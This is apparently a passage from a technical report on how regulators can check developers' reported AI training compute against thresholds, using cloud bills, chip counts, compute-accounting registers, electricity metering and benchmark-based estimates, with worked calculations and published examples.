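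Other published costs look like the same kind of calculation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 1.376 million H100 hours and $2.75 million for the open model Olmo 3.1, which is $2.00 an hour. For the reinforcement-learning stage of MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, it lists about 258,048 H800 hours and $0.53 million, or $2.05 an hour. The hours may not come from logs either. The MiniMax figure is exactly 512 chips running continuously for three weeks, and the Olmo figure matches 1,024 chips running for 56 days. These totals probably describe reserved capacity, so they are upper limits on the hours of useful training.

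The reviewer also has to know what kind of work a bill paid for, as the MiniMax stage shows. At 40% utilization, 258,048 hours give 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Denain and Wu assume only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because most of that work is generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. That would reduce the figure to between 4.6 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23. They are unsure of this range, and the appendix to the same article gives 1–10% instead.

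### Discounts, prepaid capacity and chips the developer owns

Few large developers pay the list price. For *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) requested quotes from several cloud companies and found that negotiated prices could be much lower than published ones. They used the published price for a three-year commitment as the closest match to what a developer would pay on average, even for a shorter rental. Epoch AI estimates that an H100-hour cost $1.50 to $3 in 2024. If the reviewer has only a dollar total and must also assume a utilization of 30–50%, the uncertainties in price and utilization together mean the compute estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.8.

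Customers with a long commitment pay whether or not they use the chips. For example, a year's rent for 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour comes to $175 million and covers 87.6 million accelerator-hours. If the developer trains one model on all of them for 90 days, the run uses 21.6 million accelerator-hours, and a reviewer who attributed the whole bill to it would overstate the compute by a factor of four. If the customer prepays, the invoice may also be dated months before the chips did any work, so the reviewer should match the run's start and end dates to the usage period rather than the payment date.

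Cloud invoices may also cover only part of the compute a developer uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies that include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Invoices from only one of these companies would give too low a ceiling. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, both owns and rents hardware, and Denain and Wu note that its published compute spending covers only the rented part.

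A developer that owns its chips may have no invoice for the run, only a purchase made years earlier and perhaps an internal charge between departments. For such cases, Cottier and colleagues use amortization, estimating how much value the chips lost during the run. This gives costs that are, on average, about half those based on cloud prices. The full purchase price is much further from the cost of a single run. They estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the run used up only $40 million, including electricity. A reviewer who treated the purchase price as a rental bill would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of 20.

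Google's TPUs, accelerators it designs for itself, are harder still to price because Google doesn't sell them. Cottier and colleagues put the cost to Google at about $5,000 per chip, between a manufacturing cost of $2,200–2,700 and the $9,800–12,100 that a comparable GPU would cost. They estimate that their amortized cost figures can be wrong by a factor of three or four for GPUs and five for TPUs. An operation count derived from such a cost would have at least the same error, which is too large for the count to be useful near a threshold.

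Cottier and colleagues could check their cost estimates against only two models, because developers rarely publish both the hours and the bill. Their estimate for OPT-175B, based on cloud prices, was 25% too low. The other model, BLOOM, took 1.16 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which they priced at about $1.71 per hour. BLOOM's developers had a grant of roughly $3 million. Dividing the grant by that price gives 1.75 million hours, 51% too many, because the grant also paid for experiments and smaller models. The final run used about 37% of the project's energy, or $1.2 million of the grant if costs were proportional to energy use. At the same price, that amount gives 0.70 million hours, 40% too few. The public price was apparently too high for BLOOM, but only an itemized bill would have shown by how much.

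### How much of the spending goes to final runs

A company's annual compute bill is a much weaker limit than the bill for one run. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). These totals come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

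Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. For most of the others, it guessed the number of operations and converted that to dollars. The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

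Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two companies that had published their compute spending when they sold shares to the public.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

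At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, OpenAI's $5 billion would have paid for about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 36 times the US threshold of 10^26. Final training runs account for about a tenth of that, split among several models, so a reviewer who knew only the annual bill could not tell whether any one model had passed the threshold.

The final runs' share of spending also tends to understate their share of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs took 10% of the money and ran at 40% utilization while everything else ran at 20%, they would account for 18% of the operations.

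An older estimate is much higher. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2, so the final run would be 25–83% of the total, or 45% at the median. Most of the gap is probably because they looked at single projects, such as GPT-3 and BLOOM, while a company's R&D budget also includes work that never leads to a released model. The models they studied also date from 2020 to 2022, when developers may have experimented less. Multiplying an annual bill by any of these shares gives a reviewer only a rough estimate, since using 45% instead of 10% makes the result more than four times as large.

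### What cloud companies can observe

Cloud companies know more about a customer's work than the invoice shows. Heim and colleagues drew up a list from interviews and the privacy policies of large and small companies:

| Records | Examples | Does the cloud company collect them? | Can the customer disguise them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
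| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service running | To some extent, probably at the cost of speed |
| Server | Chip utilization, memory traffic | Some companies do | To some extent, probably at the cost of speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | The company normally can't see them |

Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud companies could probably recognize large-scale pretraining and inference and estimate how many operations each used. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for months already suggests a large training run. A cloud company can't currently tell which model the customer trained, or on what data, without looking at confidential code. Secure hardware might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing other confidential information.

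The server records are the most useful to a reviewer because they could supply a utilization figure that doesn't come from the developer. With billing records alone, the reviewer still has to assume that figure. Cloud companies keep some records longer than others, so a reviewer should ask for the more detailed ones before the companies delete them.

Erben and colleagues describe two methods for turning such data into a compute budget for each customer. The theoretical method applies the hardware formula with an assumed utilization, while the empirical method uses readings such as the data traffic between chips. They expect the empirical figure to be more precise but treat both as upper bounds. They warn that a determined developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them would see the whole run.

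Erben and colleagues judge the approach favorably on technical grounds but not on legal ones. Because most data centers are outside Europe, the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or cooperate with other governments, above all the United States. They therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance, though the cloud companies could refuse. An honest developer close to the threshold would have a reason to do this, but one with something to hide would not, and its refusal would prove little as long as the scheme was voluntary.

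The Commission can get some of the same information without the cloud company's help by requesting documents and information from the developer under Article 91(1) of the AI Act. The developer should have copies of its invoices. Those copies are less independent than the cloud company's records, but forging them would be riskier than understating the total, because the originals exist elsewhere.

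### Counting the chips

A reviewer can use a chip inventory to calculate the most chip-hours the run could have used, by multiplying the number of chips the developer had by the length of the run. Vendors' purchase records are a good start, but a reviewer who has only the price paid needs to know what it covered. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a server costs about 1.64 times as much per chip as the chip alone, and that networking for the cluster raises this by another 23%. Dividing the price of a complete cluster by the price of a single chip would therefore give about twice the real number of chips.

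Purchase records also don't show whether the chips had arrived and were working when training began. Matching the serial numbers on the vendor's delivery lists with those read from the servers can help the reviewer find chips that the developer resold, left in storage or moved from one site to another. Without serial numbers, a chip that moved between two counts could appear in both.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend physical counts. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires permission to enter but no new technology. Alternatively, new chips could prove their location remotely by how quickly they answer servers around the world. That would work only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies each chip, and Scher and Thiergart think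 current chips need better protection first.

For a cluster of 100,000 H100s that is available for 90 days, the calculation is:

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million accelerator-hours

(216 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about three times the American threshold of 10^26. It is a realistic ceiling that assumes 40% utilization. The cluster could perform 7.7 × 10^26 operations at its full 16-bit peak, and twice as many at its 8-bit peak. The estimate could also be too high. If half the chips were installed only after 45 days, the chip-hours would fall to 162 million and the total to 2.3 × 10^26.

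The absolute ceiling is most useful for showing that a small developer stayed below a compute threshold. Even at their full 16-bit peak, 1,300 H100s need 90 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's higher threshold. A developer that trained in a 16-bit format and had only 1,000 H100s for 90 days can't have passed it. If the developer might have used an 8-bit format, the limit is 650 chips.

For the largest companies, the same calculation rules out almost nothing. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in units equivalent to one H100:

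| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Even the lowest number here, 551,000, would allow 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips and don't reveal how they divide them among AI research, cloud customers and other products.

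Announced purchases mislead in the same way. Erben and colleagues mention that Meta announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, more than 20 times the number it used for Llama 3.1 405B. To get a useful ceiling, the reviewer has to count only the chips that could have worked on the run together, usually those at one site or at a few sites with very fast links between them. Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for training across distant sites are improving, and that groups of about 5,000 chips might one day carry out a large run together.

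Public inventories also have gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews Epoch AI's attempts to trace the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. Epoch linked 15.7 million to companies and 1.1 million to China as a whole, while the other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. The buildings Epoch had identified housed only 15% of the total. The paper also reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centers with about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, so a cluster too small to be detected reliably could still train a model above it.

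### Compute accounting

A reviewer who knows the total capacity can subtract the compute used by every job the developer declares and examine what is left. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator shows that too few accelerator-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Heim and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean estimating the number of operations in a single workload.

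For the cluster of 100,000 H100s, an invented register might look like this:

| Use | Accelerator-hours (million) |
|---|---|
| Total capacity over 90 days | 216 |
| Declared training run | 66 |
| Experiments and smaller models | 58 |
| Inference for users | 62 |
| Repairs, tests and idle time | 18 |
| Remainder | 12 |

The remaining 12 million hours are less than 6% of the capacity, but at 40% utilization they amount to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is enough for a second, secret run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It is too little for one above 10^26 FLOP, even if the chips had worked at their full 8-bit peak the whole time.

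The missing hours could also belong to the declared run. That run took 66 million hours, or 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold of 10^26. Adding the whole remainder would bring it to 1.11 × 10^26. To rule out that the run crossed the threshold, assuming 40% utilization, the remainder would have to be no more than about 4 million hours, or 2% of the capacity. Few registers are likely to be that accurate, since repairs and idle time alone could be uncertain by that much.

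A small remainder shows that the declared jobs fill the available time, but not that they are labeled correctly. A developer could record part of the training run as experiments, or record generating answers for reinforcement learning as inference. The second kind of mislabeling would be hard to detect from outside, because chips do much the same work when generating those answers as when answering users. If a tenth of the 62 million hours of inference belonged to the declared run, the run's total would pass 10^26 with no change in the remainder.

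The reviewer therefore has to test some of the entries. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating parts of declared jobs in a separate data center that both sides trust, and comparing the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes comparing the compute in the declared jobs with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. The report lists several unsolved problems with this plan. One is predicting how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster. Without that prediction, a developer could hide other work by claiming that a declared job ran inefficiently. Another is recognizing code or data designed to pass the repeat test.

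Both works consider governments that would go to great lengths to cheat each other. A regulator examining a company can start with simpler checks. It can compare the scheduler's records with the cloud bill, check the declared inference against the number of user requests, and interview the engineers. If the inference hours are twice what the requests would need, the developer should be able to explain why.

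A large remainder is common and is not by itself a sign of a violation, especially if the developer has declared only its final runs. OpenAI's $500 million for final runs was about 7% of its compute spending in 2024, so a register listing only those runs would have left more than 90% of the spending unexplained. Epoch AI reports that inference grew to roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and most of the other half was probably experiments again.

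The pattern of the unexplained hours is more informative than their number. At 40% utilization, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million H100 hours, such as 10,000 chips running for 29 days. It would probably appear as one long job, or a chain of jobs that restart from each other's checkpoints, on chips that exchange data constantly. Experiments tend to be shorter and smaller, and inference use rises and falls with the number of users. If the unexplained hours consist of thousands of small jobs, they could include a large run only if the developer deliberately split it up to hide it.

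Compute accounting also covers only the chips on the list. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers as a separate problem from undeclared work in known ones, and even a perfect register for one cluster doesn't include chips that the developer rented elsewhere. The reviewer should therefore compare the list with the developer's purchases and with payments to every cloud company in its accounts. A large payment that matches no hardware on the list is a better reason for further questions than a large amount of unaccounted-for compute on the listed chips.

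## Checking the total against data-center power draw

A developer that owns its chips may have no cloud invoice for a run, but a reviewer can convert the run's metered electricity use into accelerator-hours and then into FLOP. EU law also requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, so a figure may already exist.

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses. A machine that draws one kilowatt (kW) for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kW, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kWh.

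### From operations to electricity and back

Epoch AI estimates the power behind each accelerator with two correction factors:

Power per accelerator at the site's meter = chip power × server overhead × PUE

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and fans that share a server with the accelerators. Epoch's value, 1.82, is the ratio of an eight-H100 server's rated power (10.2 kW) to the combined rating of its eight chips (5.6 kW). Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The difference between the two goes mostly to cooling and wiring losses. Epoch uses a PUE of 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures. An H100 rated at 700 watts (W) therefore accounts for about 1.38 kW of the site's power draw (0.7 kW × 1.82 × 1.08).

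For a run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, at 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, the calculation is:

10^26 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) = 70 million accelerator-hours

(70 × 10^6) × 1.38 kW = 97 GWh

At a constant 100 MW, enough for about 73,000 H100s, the run would take 40 days. To estimate compute from metered energy, the reviewer divides the energy by the power per accelerator and puts the resulting accelerator-hours into the hardware formula. With these assumptions, each kWh corresponds to about 10^18 FLOP, so a run at the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP would use about 9.7 GWh.

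Other chips need a different conversion. NVIDIA's newer B200 has a 16-bit peak 2.3 times that of the H100. If we assume for illustration that it draws 1,000 W and keep the other factors the same, the run needs only 61 GWh. Older chips need more energy for the same compute. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* estimates 41.6 megawatt-hours (MWh) for training four Arabic language models on A100s. The 6ND rule gives 2.15 × 10^22 FLOP for the four models together, which works out to about half as many operations per kWh as for the H100.

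| Chip | Energy for 10^26 FLOP | Time at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| A100, at Noor's efficiency | 193 GWh | 81 days |
| H100 | 97 GWh | 40 days |
| B200, assuming 1,000 W | 61 GWh | 25 days |

A reviewer who knew only that a run had used 97 GWh could therefore estimate its compute at anywhere from 5.0 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate also depends on the number format, since the run would need only half as much energy if the B200s trained in an 8-bit format at the same power and percentage of peak.

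### Rated and measured power

A manufacturer's power rating is a maximum that engineers use to plan wiring and cooling, and servers normally draw less. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory for *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. It had eight H100s and a rating of 10.2 kW, and was the type of server Epoch's factor is based on.

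| Workload | Median power (kW) | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% |
| Image classifier, batches of 512 | 4.68 | 46% |
| Image classifier, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 | 61% |
| Fine-tuning a model based on Llama 2 13B | 7.92 | 78% |
| Stress test, accelerators only | 7.97 | 78% |
| Stress test, accelerators and ordinary processors | 8.43 | 83% |

Even in a test designed to keep every part of the server busy, power draw stayed 17% below the rating. These measurements cover a single server, so *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) added data from training runs on several connected servers. It found that average power draw during intensive training was at most 76% of the rating. At 76%, an H100 accounts for 1.05 kW at the meter instead of 1.38, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 73 GWh instead of 97.

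Using rated power overestimates energy use in a forecast but underestimates compute calculated from a meter reading. Suppose a cluster of H100s used 80 GWh for a run at 40% utilization. A reviewer would calculate 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP from rated power, which is below the American threshold, but 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP from measured power, which is above it.

Newkirk and colleagues also built a statistical model that predicts a server's power from the number of operations it performs. Its average error was 11.4%, compared with 27–37% for methods based on rated power. Estimating operations from power with the same model would probably be much less accurate. In Latif and colleagues' measurements, fine-tuning and the accelerator stress test differed by less than 1% in power, even though the stress test probably performed many more operations per second because it only multiplies matrices.

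The two image-classifier runs needed about the same number of operations, since both made 200 passes over the same images, but they used very different amounts of energy. The run with small batches took over 26 hours and used 123 kWh, while the run with large batches took about five hours and used 30 kWh. A reviewer who converted both meter readings to operations at the same rate would estimate four times as much compute for the slower run.

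PUE also varies from site to site. *Noor* reports 1.35 for MeluXina, a supercomputer in Luxembourg. A reviewer who used 1.08 there would overestimate the compute by 25%. According to Newkirk and colleagues, a server's own fans count as computing equipment because they draw power through the server's plug, so cooling and losses can take more than 8% even at a PUE of 1.08. Epoch's server overhead leaves out the network switches and storage outside the server.

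### What a power trace shows

A power trace, a series of readings over time, can show when a run started and stopped. At the measured figures, 16,384 H100s draw about 17 MW at the meter during training and about 4 MW when idle, so a stop lowers the site's power by roughly 13 MW and a restart raises it again. The reviewer can compare the times of these changes with the scheduler's log and subtract the time the run was stopped from its total hours.

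Short stops are easy to miss. Meta lost less than 17 minutes on average to each interruption while training Llama 3.1 405B, so a meter that records hourly averages would show most interruptions only as shallow dips. Dips may also appear when the chips wait for the software to save a checkpoint.

Training runs sometimes stop for reasons other than faults. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how engineers trained the language model Apertus on a Swiss supercomputer that limited how long each job could run. The training software saved a checkpoint shortly before the time ran out, and the next job continued from there. A power trace of such a run could look like several shorter runs, so the reviewer should check whether each job started from the previous one's checkpoint.

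A faster meter can pick up individual training steps. In each step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. In principle, a reviewer could count these cycles and compare the count with the number of steps in the training log. Multiplying the cycle count by the batch size would give a token count that doesn't rely on the log's step numbers.

### Telling training from inference

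Over hours and days, training usually draws power more steadily than inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large, fairly constant load lasting days to months, while inference power varies with users' requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of power capacity unused at its peaks, compared with 21% for inference. But these patterns are weak evidence of training, because generating synthetic data around the clock could draw power just as steadily.

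Power measurements of a single chip can be much more specific than those of a whole data center. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which never happens during inference.

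*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) re-analyzed the same recordings with a lower sampling rate and fewer signal features, and got a lower figure of 91%. It also tested a version of the classifier built to catch disguised training. On new recordings, that version mistook the processing of users' prompts for training every time. Prompt processing resembles the forward pass in training, and many companies do a lot of it, so these false alarms would be a serious problem for a regulator.

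A regulator is more likely to have a power meter for the building than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether the cycle of training steps would still be visible in the building's power readings. The method splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a frequency that persists but may drift slowly. It detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% when the frequency drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

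The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second, so ordinary billing data would be too coarse. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 90 days of five-minute observations would produce about 260 false alarms, so the reviewer would need repeated detections before drawing a conclusion. Other equipment with a similar rhythm in its power draw can also trigger the detector.

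All these results come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues assumed between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second, but large runs can be slower. Based on Meta's batch size and chip speed, a step of Llama 3.1 405B took about six seconds in the main configuration, which is outside the range the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues say a regulator could extend the range to slower cycles by analyzing longer pieces of the power data.

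In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify chip activity from power consumption alone when a government was trying to hide it. The newer experiments are more encouraging for cases where developers don't disguise their work. However, detecting training doesn't establish how much of it took place, and generating answers during reinforcement learning would probably look like inference. To tell whether a power trace matches the run a developer has declared, a reviewer would need to predict the power signature of that workload, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

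### Testing the method on published runs

Apertus looks like a good test because its developers published its operation count, accelerator-hours and energy use. According to *Apertus* (2025), training the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 6 million accelerator-hours and about 5 GWh. The training ran on GH200 modules, which each combine an H100-class accelerator with a CPU.

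But the developers calculated the 5 GWh rather than measured it. They assumed that 4,096 modules ran for 90 days at 560 W each, which gives 8.8 million module-hours and 5.0 GWh. The 6 million recorded module-hours, which leave out failures, downtime and early performance problems, would give only 3.4 GWh at the same power. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the model's successor, also multiplies hours by 560 W. Dividing the energy by 560 W therefore can't confirm the developers' hours, because the energy was calculated from them.

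The figures can still show how a reviewer might go wrong. Suppose the reviewer starts from the 5 GWh and assumes the chips averaged 40% of their 989 trillion FLOP/s peak. At 560 W per chip, the estimate is 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the reported total and above the EU's higher threshold. The run averaged about 32% of peak over the 6 million hours, or 21% over the 8.8 million. At Epoch's 1.38 kW per chip, the estimate is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 23% too low. This estimate is closer only because the power figure is also too high, which more than offsets the high utilization figure.

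A project to train legal language models provides a better test of converting energy to hours. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) reports 65,480 kWh, tracked job by job, for over 160,000 hours on AMD's MI250 chips. Each server had four chips, each rated at 560 W. Multiplying that rating by Epoch's server overhead gives 1.02 kW per chip, and dividing the energy by that gives 64,000 hours, only 40% of the actual number. The overhead factor describes a different server, and the chips were often far from fully busy. Average server power ranged from 600 to 2,500 W across jobs, some of which were for debugging.

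The published energy per accelerator-hour varies widely:

| Source | Chip | kWh per accelerator-hour | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | H100 | 1.38 | Whole site, from rated power |
| Latif and colleagues | H100 | 0.97 | Server, measured during fine-tuning |
| *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* | A100 | 0.64 | Whole site, from rated power |
| *Apertus* | GH200 | 0.56 | Chip module, assumed |
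| *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* | MI250 | 0.41 | Jobs, tracked during the project |

The H100 and GH200 figures differ by a factor of 2.5, although the accelerators have the same peak performance. Most of the difference comes from what each source includes and whether it uses the maximum power rating. Small omissions also affect the figures. The A100 figure comes from experiments on MeluXina, whose servers have two CPUs each. The published total of 10.7 MWh matches a calculation that includes only one CPU per server, while including both would give 12.2 MWh.

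A reviewer should ask whether a stated energy figure came from a meter. Newkirk and colleagues point out that Meta estimates the carbon footprint of its Llama models from rated chip power and accelerator-hours, so the underlying energy figure can't serve as an independent check on the hours. They add that real-time power readings are usually unavailable months or years after training. A regulator that wants these readings therefore has to request them early.

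### Evidence from outside the site

A reviewer without access to the site's meter can ask the utility for its records. A monthly bill shows the whole site's energy use, and more frequent readings may show when a large load began. Vercellino and colleagues note that large cloud companies rarely disclose such data because they consider it commercially sensitive. Many smaller data centers rent space to several companies and often can't see how much power individual servers or racks use.

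Public evidence mostly shows a data center's power capacity rather than its consumption. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI catalogs large AI data centers by starting with public sources and earlier research, then confirming the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes data centers from other buildings in satellite images. Its size also gives a rough upper limit on the site's power, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Actual draw may be lower, since some of the equipment may be spare and a new site may not have all its chips yet.

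Power capacity can be well above what the chips draw. At Brookhaven, the racks could supply 70 kW to five servers, but five servers running at the median power for fine-tuning would have drawn about 40 kW. A reviewer who treated the capacity as consumption would have overestimated the energy by about 77%.

Converting capacity into chips adds another error. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW, the size above which satellites reliably find data centers, with about 10,000 H100s. That is 1 kW per chip, close to the measured 1.05 kW. At Epoch's 1.38 kW per chip, the same site would hold only about 7,300. Two analysts who agree on the site's power could therefore differ by more than a third on its chip count, even before any error in reading the images.

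### When power can settle a threshold question

Shared sites can cause the largest errors. Apertus used at most 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200s on the Swiss supercomputer. If every GH200 drew the same power, attributing all their electricity to Apertus would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.6. Even a meter for one project can include electricity used outside the training run. For Apertus 1.5, the developers logged about 2 million accelerator-hours of production training, but the whole project had an allocation of 9 million. The logs exclude some training phases as well as experiments and evaluations, so the reviewer has to decide which of the other hours to count.

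When the reviewer knows the chip type and has a meter that covers only the run, three main sources of error remain. Utilization typically ranges from 30% to 50%, so assuming a single value can put the estimate off by a factor of about 1.3. Server power contributes a factor of about 1.1, as does PUE if it could be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.35. The combined error is a factor of about 1.4 if the errors are independent, or 1.6 if they all push the same way. If the chip could be either an H100 or a B200, a wrong guess alone changes the result by a factor of 1.6.

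Uncertainty about utilization makes an estimate from electricity use too imprecise for a run near a threshold. If a cluster of H100s used 7 GWh, the estimate is 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.19 × 10^25 at 50%. These estimates fall on either side of the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so we can't tell from electricity use alone which side the model is on, even with a perfectly accurate meter.

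Power is more useful for showing that a site was too small. At the measured 1.05 kW per chip, a site with H100s and a limit of 1 MW could perform at most 7.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit peak. A run of that length on that site alone would therefore have stayed below 10^25. The reviewer has to be sure which chips the site used, though, because with B200s, under the same assumptions as before, the ceiling would be about 1.2 × 10^25.

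Metered energy can also reveal a large understatement. Suppose a developer reports 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but a meter that covers only the H100s assigned to the run shows 20 GWh. That much energy would correspond to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, and 1.4 × 10^25 even at 20%. The reported figure would require average utilization of about 6%, so the developer would have to show that the chips sat idle or did other work for much of the time.

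## Estimating a run when the developer discloses little

Most developers of leading models publish neither token counts nor chip-hours, and an outsider can't demand their logs, invoices or meter readings. Outsiders have to rely on the model's performance, remarks by executives and engineers, press reports, and estimates of how many chips the company had. Epoch AI used such evidence to compile a list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the EU's higher threshold. It couldn't rule out another 22, though they are probably below the threshold.

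The quality of the evidence varies widely within the list. Some developers published parameters and tokens, so Epoch could use the 6ND rule. For Mistral Large, it divided a known training cost by a cloud company's price to get 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It gave no number for OpenAI's video model Sora, but judged it probably above the threshold because Meta's Movie Gen took slightly under 10^25 FLOP, Sora's videos were better and OpenAI had more hardware.

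### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Language models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI uses this relationship in reverse:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models with known training compute and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the known models' scores to their compute.
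3. Find the unknown model's score on each curve and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results.
5. Test the method by leaving out known models and estimating their compute from the others.
6. Combine the result with any evidence about the developer's hardware.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the curve for each benchmark is score = C / (C + M), where C is the training compute and M is the compute at which a model answers half the questions correctly. Solving for C gives:

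C = M × score / (1 − score)

| Benchmark | M (FLOP) | Unknown model's score | Implied compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 × 10^25 | 60% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| B | 2.0 × 10^25 | 45% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| C | 0.6 × 10^25 | 80% | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The median is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had at most 5,000 H100s for 60 days, a 16-bit training run could not have used more than 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Small differences in score can mean large differences in estimated compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. If a different prompt raised a model's score by 4 points, the estimate would more than double. Estimates are even more sensitive at high scores. On benchmark A, going from 50% to 55% raises the estimate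 by about a fifth, but going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles it, from 9 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Tests on models with known compute

Epoch tested the method by leaving out single models and, in one case, the whole Llama 3 family.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
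| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

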